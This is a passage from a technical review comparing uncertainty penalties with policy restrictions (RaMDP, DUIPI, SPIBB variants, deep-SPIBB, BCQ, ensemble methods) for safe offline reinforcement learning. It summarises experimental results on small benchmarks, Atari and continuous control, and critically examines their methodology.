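Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question both safeguards. In their example, the log covers only one of two actions, and that action gives a reward half the time. With a strong enough uncertainty penalty, the policy chooses the logged action forever, even if the unknown one is much better. A policy trained without a penalty on many plausible environments learns to try the unknown action briefly after deployment and keep whichever action gives more reward. It loses a little if the unknown action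 is worse and gains a lot if it is better. But this requires permission to experiment on the real system, and on a gas turbine even a brief trial of a bad setting could be expensive.

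## Direct comparisons on small problems

Theory doesn't settle how an uncertainty penalty compares with a restriction based on visit counts, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The most informative experiments use test problems with 25 or 50 states, which are small enough to run thousands of times.

### A grid with 25 squares

Laroche and colleagues started with the five-by-five grid on which they found the chimaeras. The only reward there is 1 for reaching the goal. The logs contained between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, each one run of the baseline from start to goal. With 100,000 repetitions, the 1%-CVaR is the average over the 1,000 worst repetitions.

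RaMDP and Π≤b-SPIBB had the best mean performance. With small logs, however, RaMDP sometimes produced catastrophic policies that pulled its 1%-CVaR (the mean over the worst 1% of runs) below the baseline, while that of Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above it. Πb-SPIBB did slightly worse than Π≤b-SPIBB on both measures. HCPI was also nearly safe, but its mean performance remained well below the optimum even with large logs.

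Laroche and colleagues also tested Robust MDP, which looks for the policy with the best worst case over all models compatible with the log. It did worse than Basic RL on both measures. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log has the most data, and did not head for the goal. RaMDP did the same when its penalty was too strong. The agent can be confident of its reward there, but that reward is zero. Caution about uncertain estimates therefore made the policy much worse than the baseline, which does reach the goal.

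### Fifty states and a strong baseline

A single grid might suit one method, so Laroche and colleagues also used the Random MDPs benchmark, which generates a new problem for every run. Each problem has 50 states and four actions, and every action can lead to four different states. The only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, which the generator places in the hardest state to reach. The optimal policy's average return is about 0.6, the discounted value of a reward roughly ten steps away.

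The generator builds the baseline from the optimal action values. It first gives better actions higher probabilities, then moves probability from the best action to others in randomly chosen states until performance falls to a set target. In the hardest version, that target is nine tenths of the way from the performance of a uniformly random policy to that of the optimal one.

With this strong baseline, Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean, followed by RaMDP, Πb-SPIBB and, close behind, Basic RL. Only the two SPIBB methods, which restrict the policy, also did well in the 1%-CVaR, so there was no trade-off between the average and the worst runs. With a weak baseline, Basic RL and RaMDP led on both measures.

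The way the generator builds the baseline probably helped, because the actions this baseline rarely takes are usually bad, and a method loses little by refusing to take them more often. A handwritten baseline may rarely take some good actions too.

### A second goal that the baseline doesn't know about

Nadjahi and colleagues changed the benchmark in a way that addresses this. After generating the baseline, they made another randomly chosen state a second goal, also worth 1, so the baseline reaches it only by chance. The new goal is easier to reach than the original, which is the hardest state to reach. They said they wanted to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative than SPIBB but still safe, so they designed the change to bring out a strength of their own method.

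The change leaves much more room for improvement. Suppose the original goal is ten steps away and the baseline performs at 0.56, compared with an optimum of 0.60. If the second goal is five steps away, the optimum rises to about 0.77. The possible gain grows from 0.04 to as much as 0.21, depending on how often the baseline happens to reach the new goal. The same loss also looks smaller on the normalised scale, where a drop of 0.04 scores −1 in the original problem but could score only about −0.2 in the new one. Scores from the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable, even though the baseline is labelled 0.9 in both.

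With the second goal, Basic RL and RaMDP had higher means than all the restriction methods. In the earlier version, Basic RL had a lower mean than both SPIBB methods. The ranking probably changed because the best policy now differs much more from the baseline, so staying close to the baseline sacrifices more performance. Whether penalties do better on average than restrictions therefore seems to depend on how much changing the policy can improve performance.

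In the worst runs, however, basic RL and RaMDP were again unsafe, and the SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB methods were again safe. Approx-Soft-SPIBB beat both hard-threshold methods on the mean and on the 1%-CVaR. Nadjahi and colleagues also looked at the worst 0.1% of runs for baselines of different strengths. RaMDP was unsafe with strong baselines and with small logs. Approx-Soft-SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories.

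The experiments also included a version of Soft-SPIBB that stops after one improvement step, which makes the policy satisfy the extra condition in one of the paper's safety theorems. This version was no safer in practice, and with large logs it performed worse than the full algorithm.

### Nine algorithms and a river

These experiments included only one successful penalty method, RaMDP. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) added DUIPI and R-MIN, which made it possible to compare the two families. They tested nine algorithms: Basic RL, three penalties (RaMDP, DUIPI and R-MIN) and five restrictions (Πb-SPIBB, Π≤b-SPIBB, Approx-Soft-SPIBB and their own two variants of it). Scholl implemented all nine in a single framework, so differences in programming style are less likely to explain the results. They ran each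 algorithm 10,000 times on each of two benchmarks.

One benchmark was Random MDPs with the strong baseline and the second goal. The other was Wet Chicken, a never-ending task in which a person steers a boat on a river that leads to a waterfall. The river is a five-by-five grid, which gives 25 states. The person earns more the closer they are to the waterfall, but falling over it sends them back to the start. They have five actions: drift, paddle back at half or full strength, or move left or right.

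The river is more unpredictable in some places than in others. Along one bank there is no current, but turbulence can push the boat up to 3.5 squares in either direction. Along the opposite bank the current carries the boat 2.4 squares towards the waterfall at every step, and turbulence changes that by at most 1.1 squares. Ten trials of an action therefore give a much more accurate estimate of its effect near the second bank than near the first.

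The baseline is a simple rule that an engineer might write. The boat heads for the middle square and paddles back at full strength once it is there. In 10% of steps it picks one of the five actions at random, so that the log contains some data about alternatives. The baseline scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 43.1 for the optimal policy, so it is about 41% of the way from random to optimal.

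The rule can obviously be improved. From the middle square, paddling back at full strength puts the boat on average 1.3 squares from the start, while half strength puts it 2.2 squares away, still with no chance of going over the waterfall on that step. But Scholl and colleagues set the threshold for the hard restrictions to 7 on this benchmark, so the policy can't take an action more often than the baseline does until it has been tried eight times. The baseline chooses half strength in only 2% of its visits to the middle square, so eight trials take about 400 visits.

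### What Scholl and colleagues found

The table describes how the methods compared as the logs grew.

| Method | Random MDPs, mean | Random MDPs, 1%-CVaR | Wet Chicken, mean | Wet Chicken, 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaMDP (penalty) | Top two from 20 trajectories | Very poor, especially with small logs | Best | Behind the restrictions |
| DUIPI (penalty) | Top two from 20 trajectories | Very poor below 100 trajectories, best above | Among the two worst | Behind the restrictions |
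| R-MIN (penalty) | Poor with very small logs, then catches up | Very poor, especially with small logs | Extremely poor with small logs, then much better | Behind the restrictions |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB (restriction) | Next after RaMDP and DUIPI, near Basic RL | Best restriction | Second to RaMDP | Best |
| Approx- and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB (restrictions) | Slightly lower | Close behind | Good | Close behind |
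| Πb- and Π≤b-SPIBB (restrictions) | Lowest | Good, but lowest of the restrictions | Good | Lowest of the restrictions |
| Basic RL | Near Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB | Worst overall | Among the two worst | Too low to appear on the chart |

Scholl and colleagues conclude that penalties tend to do better on the mean and restrictions in the 1%-CVar, especially when data are scarce. Their results support the finding about the 1%-CVaR more broadly than the one about the mean. All five restrictions beat all three penalties in the worst runs on Wet Chicken, and on Random MDPs when there were fewer than about 100 trajectories. On the mean, RaMDP beat the restrictions on both benchmarks, DUIPI only on Random MDPs, and R-MIN on neither, so the claim that penalties have the higher mean depends heavily on RaMDP.

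Basic RL had lower mean performance than RaMDP and DUIPI on Random MDPs, although it is the only one of the three that simply maximises estimated performance. Scholl and colleagues suggest that accounting for uncertainty also improves average performance. This agrees with Buckman and colleagues, who argue that a policy chosen for its high estimate is often one whose performance has been greatly overestimated.

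Πb-SPIBB, which has a safety theorem, had the lowest 1%-CVaR of the five restrictions, while Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which has no safety proof, had the highest. The 1%-CVaR depends on how much a method improves on the baseline in its worst runs, as well as on whether it avoids doing worse. A method that always returned the baseline would have a normalised 1%-CVaR of zero, and a method whose worst runs still improved on the baseline would have a positive one. A looser restriction can therefore score higher, as long as the extra freedom rarely does harm.

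### The two results for DUIPI

DUIPI, which penalises uncertain action values, had the best 1%-CVaR of all nine algorithms on Random MDPs with more than about 100 trajectories, and one of the two best means. In their longer paper, Scholl and colleagues call Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB the safest of all the penalty and restriction methods on both benchmarks. But in their own chart, DUIPI is safer on Random MDPs with larger datasets, and they write in the caption that the restriction methods lose to it in the long run.

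The change at about 100 trajectories may have to do with the imaginary trials DUIPI adds to the log. With 50 states and a weight of 0.1 for each, every state-action pair starts with five imaginary trials. If a trajectory takes about ten steps, 100 trajectories contain about 1,000 decisions, or an average of five for each of the 200 pairs. In smaller logs, most pairs have more imaginary trials than real ones, so rarely tried actions can look too good for the same reason that untried ones did in the original version. This calculation is rough, but it would explain why DUIPI was so unreliable with small logs and so good with larger ones.

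On Wet Chicken, DUIPI and Basic RL had the lowest means. This is odd, because DUIPI measures how variable each action's outcomes are, and the river is much more variable in some places than in others. RaMDP only counts trials, yet it had the best mean. Scholl and colleagues think DUIPI had trouble estimating the variance in this environment.

One possible cause is DUIPI's assumption that the errors of different estimates are unrelated. In Wet Chicken, drifting and paddling back from any square in a lane lead to the same few squares, and every fall leads to the same starting point, so an error in the value of one of those squares affects many actions at once. Schneegass and colleagues found that DUIPI did badly on RiverSwim for a similar reason. Running their slower version, which tracks the correlations, on Wet Chicken would test this explanation.

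In the tests by Scholl and colleagues, DUIPI was the only penalty method that beat the restriction methods in the worst runs, as measured by 1%-CVaR. However, the tested version also restricts the policy through an added rule against untried actions, so its success can't be credited to the penalty alone.

### Comparing methods that measure uncertainty in the same way

The average results of the two families depend both on whether the algorithms use a penalty or a restriction and on how they measure uncertainty. Two pairs among the nine algorithms make it easier to separate these effects.

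RaMDP and Approx-Soft-SPIBB both treat uncertainty as proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. RaMDP subtracts it from the rewards, while Approx-Soft-SPIBB uses it to limit changes to the policy. On both benchmarks, RaMDP had the higher mean and Approx-Soft-SPIBB the higher 1%-CVaR. This is the study's clearest evidence for the trade-off between average and worst-case performance.

R-MIN and Πb-SPIBB both use visit counts to separate well-tried state-action pairs from rarely tried ones, although with different thresholds. Πb-SPIBB had the better 1%-CVaR on both benchmarks. R-MIN had no clear advantage in the mean to make up for this, and its mean was poor with very small logs, probably because nearly all pairs then fall below the threshold. R-MIN gives all those pairs the same worst possible value, so it has no basis for choosing between them, whereas Πb-SPIBB follows the baseline.

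Restricting the policy did better in the worst runs in both pairs. Its average performance was clearly worse only in the $1/\sqrt N$ pair.

### Do restrictions give good policies more consistently?

In the abstract of their first paper, Scholl and colleagues say that restricting the set of policies "more consistently produces good policies" and is therefore safer. Their evidence is the 1%-CVaR. They do not report the variance of the results or the share of runs in which a method fell below the baseline.

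The 1%-CVaR measures how bad the worst runs are, not how often a method produces a good policy. Suppose a penalty scores 0.9 in 99% of runs and −1 in the rest, while a restriction scores 0.1 in 99% of runs and −0.1 in the rest. The restriction has the better 1%-CVaR (−0.1 compared with −1), but most people would say that the penalty produces good policies more consistently. The experiments support only the narrower claim that the worst policies from restrictions are usually less bad than the worst from penalties.

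When logs are very small, part of this result follows from how the methods are defined. Ten trajectories of ten steps contain 100 decisions, or two per state on average in Random MDPs. With the threshold of 10 that Scholl and colleagues used there, Πb-SPIBB can change the policy only in states with at least 22 visits. It therefore returns a policy very close to the baseline, so its 1%-CVaR has to be close to zero, and an engineer could get the same protection by keeping the baseline.

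Small problems test the soft restrictions more severely, because these methods can change the policy on very little data. With the budget that Scholl and colleagues gave Approx-Soft-SPIBB on Random MDPs, it can move 29% of the probability between two actions that have each been tried once. Its good results with the smallest logs are therefore meaningful, as are the results with medium-sized logs, where all the methods change the policy substantially. With medium-sized logs, the restrictions still did better than RaMDP and R-MIN in the worst runs, but on Random MDPs they did worse than DUIPI.

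Scholl and colleagues also chose every method's settings by a search on the same two benchmarks, which someone with a single log cannot do. Changing the settings can produce the same kind of trade-off within one family. When Nadjahi and colleagues varied the threshold for SPIBB, the mean rose as safety fell. Some of the difference between penalties and restrictions may therefore reflect how strong each one was, and a stronger penalty might have improved the worst runs while lowering the mean. On the grid, however, there was little room to strengthen the penalty, because a slightly stronger one produced a RaMDP policy that no longer headed for the goal.

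### Who ran the tests, and whether anyone has repeated them

All of these comparisons come from developers of one of the competing methods. Laroche and Tachet des Combes co-wrote both SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues introduced Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the restriction that did best in their tests. Steffen Udluft, one of the group, also co-wrote DUIPI and the paper they cite for Wet Chicken. The group therefore had a stake in both families, but DUIPI did badly on Wet Chicken, and there is no sign that Udluft's connection tilted the results towards penalties.

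Nobody seems to have independently repeated the full comparison since 2022. Later work has reused parts of it, mostly to test new restrictions. *More for Less* (2023) covers the five-by-five grid, Wet Chicken and a third problem with 376 states, and reports 1,000 runs for each log size. In all three problems, the CVaR of Basic RL was well below the baseline for several log sizes, while the methods designed for safe policy improvement were more reliable. These results confirm that some safeguard is needed, but they don't show which kind is better.

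*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) tests a newer restriction on a ten-by-ten grid. The baseline policy acts optimally except in a few states, where it picks the worst action 90% of the time. Raising the visit threshold improved the worst runs but lowered the mean, so the trade-off appears again within a single restriction. Galesloot and colleagues used four benchmarks, but compared only safe policy improvement with and without a shield.

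The studies also agree less closely than they appear to, because they may not have tested the same version of RaMDP. On Random MDPs, Nadjahi and colleagues found that RaMDP stopped trying to reach the goal once $\kappa$ was 0.0035 or more. Scholl and colleagues used a $\kappa$ of 0.05 on the same benchmark, about 14 times as large, and RaMDP had one of the two best means. The published formula does not easily explain why RaMDP would give up on the goal at 0.0035. With that $\kappa$ and a discount factor of 0.95, the penalties along a route of logged actions add up to at most 0.07, while reaching the goal is worth about 0.6. The two implementations probably differed in how they scaled the penalty or treated untried actions. RaMDP's worst runs were bad in both, which makes that result more credible, but a setting from one study may not carry over to the other implementation.

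## Direct comparisons with neural networks

Visit counts stop being useful when states are images or continuous measurements. Both safeguards then depend on an estimate of how much relevant evidence the log contains, and that estimate can be wrong. The two most direct comparisons of a penalty with a restriction in this setting are by Laroche and colleagues and by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Romain Laroche and Remi Tachet des Combes, who created SPIBB, worked on both.

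The proofs also apply less directly to neural networks. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that the standard methods for safe policy improvement assume that the model's states are the real states. A network learns its own representation of the states, which can make two situations that call for different actions look alike.

### Counting similar states

Laroche and colleagues replaced the visit count with a pseudo-count. Every recorded trial of the same action adds

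$$\max\{0,\;1-d\},$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the current state and the state in which the trial took place. Three trials at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.2 add 0.9, 0.6 and 0, which makes a pseudo-count of 1.5.

A distance-based pseudo-count works only if distance is a good guide to similarity. Ten trials in exactly the current state give a pseudo-count of 10, and so do a hundred trials at a distance of 0.9, although these may be poor evidence about the current state. The pseudo-count also depends on the units. If a turbine log records temperature in degrees and valve position as a fraction, a difference of one degree lowers the pseudo-count as much as moving the valve from fully closed to fully open. Laroche and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which the distance makes sense.

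SPIBB-DQN uses the pseudo-count to decide which actions belong to the bootstrapped set $\mathcal B$. It builds on DQN (deep Q-network), in which a network learns action values by fitting a target for each recorded step. Plain DQN computes this target from the reward and the highest estimated value in the next state $s'$, even if the log contains no trial of that action. The SPIBB-DQN target is

$$r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\in\mathcal B}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')+\Big(\sum_{a'\notin\mathcal B}\pi_b(a'\mid s')\Big)\max_{a'\notin\mathcal B}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

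This applies the Πb-SPIBB rule to the next state. With a threshold of zero it is plain DQN.

Pseudo-counts are slow to compute because the algorithm compares every recorded state with every other. Computing them for 10,000 steps took about 20 minutes. The time grows with the square of the number of steps, so a million steps would take about 140 days.

### The helicopter task

The task is to land a simulated helicopter near one corner of a square. It starts near the opposite corner with a random velocity, and the policy chooses backward, zero or forward thrust in each of two directions, which gives nine actions. Random noise disturbs the position and velocity at every step. The episode ends when the helicopter leaves the square. The reward is 10 if it is then within about 0.07 of the target corner, and falls with distance to −1 at a third or more. Flying too fast also ends the episode with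 −1. The baseline is a DQN policy whose online training stopped early, with some randomness added to its choices.

Laroche and colleagues drew 20 logs of each size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 steps) and trained 15 times on each log, which makes 300 runs per threshold at each size.

| Method | Mean | 10%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | Well below the baseline | The worst possible |
| SPIBB-DQN, threshold 1 or more | Well above the baseline | Above the baseline only from a threshold of 8 |

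A threshold of 1 is too low to protect the worst runs, which someone who looked only at the mean would have missed. The 10%-CVaR is uncertain, because the worst 30 of 300 runs could all come from two unlucky logs.

With neural networks, bad runs can also come from the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. The small problems lacked this cause. In a preliminary test on a single log, plain DQN learned very different policies depending on the seed. Its average return on that log was 1.7, compared with −0.5 across the logs of the same size in the main experiment. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on the same log with a threshold of 4 or more.

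Laroche and colleagues tested RaMDP, the penalty method, at eight strengths from $\kappa=0.001$ to $0.1$, with 75 runs each. It did slightly better than plain DQN but stayed far below the baseline at every strength.

The settings may explain part of this. Every recorded action has a pseudo-count of at least 1, because the count includes its own trial. If the neural version lowers the recorded rewards, as the tabular one does, it deducts at most $\kappa$ from each. At the highest $\kappa$ and with the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, even an endless series of deductions adds up to at most 1, while a good landing is worth up to 10. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that RaMDP did as well as Soft-SPIBB in other SPIBB experiments when its penalty strength was finely tuned and the uncertainty estimates were good, including estimates based on Euclidean distance. The helicopter result is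 therefore strong evidence that the restriction improves on plain DQN, but weaker evidence against penalties in general.

### Estimating uncertainty from images

Euclidean distance is of little use for images, since moving a small ball across the screen changes only a few pixels. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used an ensemble with random priors. They create five networks with fixed random weights, called priors, and train a second network to copy each of them on the states in the log, with a little noise added to the targets. Every network outputs 64 numbers. The uncertainty of a state depends mainly on the average squared copying error,

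$$\frac{1}{64\cdot5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big\lVert f_i(s)-p_i(s)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a prior and $f_i$ its copy. A further term raises the uncertainty when the five errors differ from one another. The copies should be accurate in states like those in the log and poor elsewhere.

Such an uncertainty estimate can be too low in a state unlike any in the log, because a copy may happen to match its prior there. The mistake can't be detected from the log, which has no data on that state. The estimate also doesn't depend on rewards or next states, so it is low for a familiar state even if outcomes there vary so much that the action values are still poorly estimated.

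*UNIQ* is more favourable to ordinary ensembles, citing evidence that their disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. But reliable uncertainty estimates on most inputs may not be enough, because policy optimisation favours actions with a high estimated value and a low penalty, and so tends to select actions whose uncertainty is underestimated.

### Splitting the estimate into two parts

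Estimating the uncertainty of a state and an action together turned out to be especially hard. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the ensemble only for the state and combine it with the estimated baseline probability $\hat\beta(a\mid s)$, which another network learns by predicting the recorded action from the state:

$$u(s,a)=\frac{u(s)}{\sqrt{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}}.$$

With exact counts, this is the usual $1/\sqrt N$. If a state has 100 visits and the baseline takes an action in 4% of them, then $u(s)=0.1$ and $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$, so the action's uncertainty is $0.1/0.2=0.5=1/\sqrt4$. If the baseline is estimated correctly, the formula always gives a rare action higher uncertainty than a common one in the same state.

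On the Atari game Seaquest, deep-SPIBB did much better with this estimate than with an ensemble trained on states and actions together. But using $1/\sqrt{\hat\beta(a\mid s)}$ alone, which ignores state uncertainty, also beat the joint ensemble. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that state uncertainty either matters little in this game or is estimated too poorly to add much.

In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) also found that counts estimated from a network's internal features were usable for states, but that counts for states and actions together could not separate recorded actions from unrecorded ones in the same state. They then used the state counts to vary the strength of the CQL penalty. On 17 Atari games with 1% of the data and five seeds, the version that keeps one confidence level throughout deployment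 scored 56.2, compared with 56.9 for ordinary CQL. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this is only a rough test of what state counts contribute.

If the state part adds little, deep-SPIBB on Atari works much like BCQ, so good results there are stronger evidence for restricting the policy than for measuring uncertainty.

### The same estimate in a penalty and a restriction

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the same uncertainty estimate, $u(s,a)$, for both safeguards. The penalty subtracts $\alpha\,u(s,a)$ from the training target of each recorded step. Deep-SPIBB limits changes to the policy with the Soft-SPIBB budget $\epsilon$, using $u(s,a)$ as the error term and $\hat\beta$ as the baseline. A training budget $\epsilon_{\rm train}$ limits the policy used to compute action values, and a deployment budget $\epsilon_{\rm eval}$ limits the policy that finally acts. The standard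 version sets the two budgets equal, while the generalised version tunes them separately. With $\epsilon_{\rm train}=0$, the network learns the action values of the baseline itself, and the final policy improves on it only once. This keeps inflated values of unfamiliar actions from spreading to earlier states. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues varied both budgets on Seaquest and Pong, a small training budget with a larger deployment budget generally worked best.

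They first tested the methods on two simple tasks. In Cartpole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 steps. In Catch, it receives a small image and has ten steps to move a paddle under a falling ball. For each task they produced five types of log, with ten seeds per type. Three types came from a half-trained policy, five such policies, and random actions. The other two were equal mixtures of random actions with those of either a half-trained or an expert policy.

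The generalised restriction had a higher mean than the penalty on all ten types of log, and the standard restriction on nine.

The Atari experiments used 1% of a standard collection of recorded games and three random seeds. Their scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, gets 1.

| Task | Penalty | Deep-SPIBB | BCQ and CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
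| Cartpole (20,000 steps) | Better than BCQ and CQL | Best, by a wide margin over BCQ and CQL | Well behind |
| Catch (2,000 steps) | Far behind | About level with BCQ and CQL | Slightly ahead on one type of log |
| Atari (1% of the data) | Never reached 1 | Usually 2 to 4 | BCQ slightly lower, CQL about the same |

This reverses the result on small problems, where RaMDP usually had a higher mean than the restrictions. The penalty did well on Cartpole, which describes each state with a few numbers, but got worse as the states became images, perhaps because the uncertainty became harder to estimate. Deep-SPIBB lost its advantage over BCQ and CQL on the image tasks, but its performance did not collapse.

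These results are all averages. They don't measure the worst runs, and three or ten seeds would be far too few to do so. The Atari result is still relevant to safety, because a method that does worse on average than imitating the logged behaviour is hardly a safe replacement for the baseline.

### The strongest settings

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods behave at extreme hyperparameter settings. As $\epsilon$ falls to zero, deep-SPIBB returns the estimated baseline, however bad the uncertainty estimate is. As $\alpha$ grows, the rewards stop mattering and the penalty produces the policy with the lowest total uncertainty. If some uncertainties are mistakenly low, a strong penalty steers the policy towards those errors, while a weak one leaves it exposed to inflated action values, so there may be no safe value of $\alpha$.

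In the three-action example, the rare action has an estimated value of 13.0, a true value of 6.0 and a correct uncertainty of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$. Suppose a network instead estimates that uncertainty as 0.04, below the usual action's 0.05.

| Method | True value, correct uncertainty | True value, mistaken uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $c=8$ | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Penalty, $c=1{,}000$ | 10.0 | 6.0 |
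| Soft budget, $\epsilon=0.05$ | 9.67 | 7.85 |
| Soft budget, $\epsilon=0.005$ | 10.03 | 9.85 |
| Soft budget, $\epsilon=0$ | 10.074 | 10.074 |

With the mistaken estimate, the penalty selects the rare action at every strength. The budget of 0.05 also does much more damage than before, because changes to the policy now use less of it. Bad uncertainty estimates can therefore harm a restricted policy too, but here a smaller budget always reduces the loss, and a budget of zero removes it. The split estimate would prevent this mistake by giving the rare action a higher uncertainty than the usual one. It cannot prevent the same mistake in comparing two states, where a strong penalty would draw the policy towards the state that wrongly looks familiar.

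Falling back on the baseline requires a good copy of it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that with finitely many actions, predicting the recorded action is easier than estimating uncertainty over all states and actions. This is plausible, but with a poor copy, deep-SPIBB would also lack a safe extreme setting.

### Was the penalty given a fair chance?

The two methods used the same uncertainty estimate but applied it to different actions. The penalty lowers the targets of recorded steps only, so if the log never contains an action in similar states, the network extrapolates that action's value without any penalty. DUIPI needed an extra rule for untried actions even on small problems, but the penalty here has no such rule. Deep-SPIBB covers these actions because it tightly limits any increase in the probability of an action that the baseline almost never takes.

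Other neural penalties close this gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes one that subtracts the uncertainty of the learned policy's next action from the target, whether or not that action is in the log. Brandfonbrener and colleagues did not test this kind of penalty.

The range of strengths may also have been a problem. Each method was tested at four strengths, and the penalty was scaled by the average uncertainty, so a strength of 3 takes about 3 points off the reward for an average recorded step. Cartpole gives at most 1 point per step, so at that strength dropping the pole immediately generally scores better than balancing it, because the deductions end with the episode. On Atari, the weakest setting was 0.1 per step. A perfect game of Pong scores 21 points over more than a thousand decisions, so even this is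 several times the average reward, and weaker penalties might have done better.

Like Scholl and colleagues, Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose each method's best setting by testing in the real environment. The generalised restriction has a second budget to tune, so they may also have chosen its setting from more combinations.

Deep-SPIBB works only with a finite list of actions. In each state it moves probability from one action to another, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this when an action is a continuous quantity, such as a fuel flow. Continuous control usually needs a separate network for the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that optimising such a policy inevitably trades off errors in different states, so it would be harder to enforce a limit exactly in each state.

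### Later tests with better estimates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates to help deep-SPIBB, whereas Buckman and colleagues had predicted in 2020 that such estimates would make distance-based methods obsolete. Some existing estimates may have been better than their reputation. In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) revisited one that also relies on copying a random network. Earlier work had judged it too weak to identify unfamiliar actions. Nikulin and colleagues traced its failure to the way the random network combined state and action, which made the penalty hard for the policy to minimise. After they changed this, the method performed about as well as ensembles, though they tested it on continuous control.

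*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* provides the most informative recent test of penalties for discrete actions. SAC-N takes the ensemble's lowest value for each action separately, as if all actions could be at their worst at once. The paper's new penalty accounts for how the errors of different actions are related by using the worst combination of values within an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the estimated distribution. An "Epinet", a single network with an extra random input, can estimate this distribution instead of an ensemble. The scores below are averages over logs from three policies that treat risk differently, and a score of 100 corresponds to the risk-neutral policy.

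| Task and log size | SAC-N | Ellipsoid with Epinet | Policies that produced the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 77 | 90 |
| CartPole, 10,000 steps | 96 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 steps | 93 | 102 | 89 |

On LunarLander, where the policy lands a small spacecraft, the better estimate turned a large loss into a gain with only 1,000 steps of data. On CartPole, it hardly helped with the same amount of data, and keeping the old policy would have been better than using any of the study's five penalties. The amount of data still mattered more on CartPole than the quality of the estimate.

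The same study also tested its penalties on five Atari games. They consistently beat BRAC-BCQ, a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and the Epinet version matched CQL in Pong and Breakout. A penalty on uncertain action values can therefore work on images, although the 2022 results alone might suggest otherwise. But unlike deep-SPIBB, BRAC-BCQ does not base its restriction on uncertainty, so the result does not show that the new penalties would beat deep-SPIBB.

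*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* presents a newer way to restrict the policy. Its policy departs from the baseline only for actions that have enough recorded states within a fixed radius and whose average recorded return is at least as high as the average for the state. Otherwise it defers to the previous decision-maker. In a comparison with methods including CQL, SPIBB and a pessimistic method called PQI, on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own decisions. The new policy deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, and the values were estimated from the records, not measured by treating patients.

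No later study seems to have repeated the 2022 comparison using the same neural uncertainty estimate for both a penalty and a restriction. Such a study would most naturally compare the ellipsoid penalty with deep-SPIBB, using an Epinet for both and enough logs to measure the worst runs.

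## Evidence from continuous control benchmarks

The torque on a robot's joint and the fuel flow in a turbine can take any value within a range, so a learner cannot compare every possible action. Instead, one network, the actor, outputs an action, and other networks, the critics, estimate its value. Training adjusts the actor to output actions with higher estimates. Deep-SPIBB needs a finite list of actions, so the usual continuous control benchmarks include no restriction of that kind. They compare ensemble penalties with looser ways of staying near the data.

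### The lowest of many estimates

An, Moon and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, introduced the ensemble penalties SAC-N and EDAC. SAC-N trains $N$ critics towards the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the actor itself would take next. The actor then maximises the same minimum. The penalty therefore covers actions that never appear in the log, unlike the one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested. But it can take up to 500 critics and three million training steps to work well, as Beeson and Montana (2023) point out in *Balancing policy constraint and ensemble size in uncertainty-based offline reinforcement learning*.

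SAC-N needs so many critics because their estimates tend to slope the same way. Let $x$ be the distance from a recorded action, and suppose two critics estimate the value as $10+x$ and $9+x$. They disagree by 1 everywhere, but their minimum, $9+x$, still rises with $x$, so the actor keeps moving away from the data. If the estimates were $10+x$ and $10-x$, the minimum would be highest at the recorded action and the actor would stay there. EDAC adds a training term that discourages similar slopes. According to Beeson and Montana, the term can cut the ensemble to a tenth of its size without hurting performance.

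### Staying near the recorded actions

In continuous tasks, BCQ uses a network that generates actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts these candidates slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. This method is a support limit because it rules out actions unlike those in the data. It comes closest to a true restriction, although the limit doesn't depend on how much data there is.

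*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced BCQ, includes an early comparison with ensembles, using expert demonstrations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Policies trained to minimise the disagreement among four or ten critics had stable value estimates but strayed from the expert's actions and scored lower than BCQ. A much larger ensemble might have done better. In *Why so pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum argue that restricting the policy to the data's support is too pessimistic because it treats every action outside the data as potentially disastrous, and they propose an ensemble penalty instead.

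TD3+BC uses an imitation term. For each recorded state $s$ and action $a$, the actor's output $\mu(s)$ minimises

$$-\alpha\,\bar Q(s,\mu(s))+\frac{\lVert\mu(s)-a\rVert^2}{n},$$

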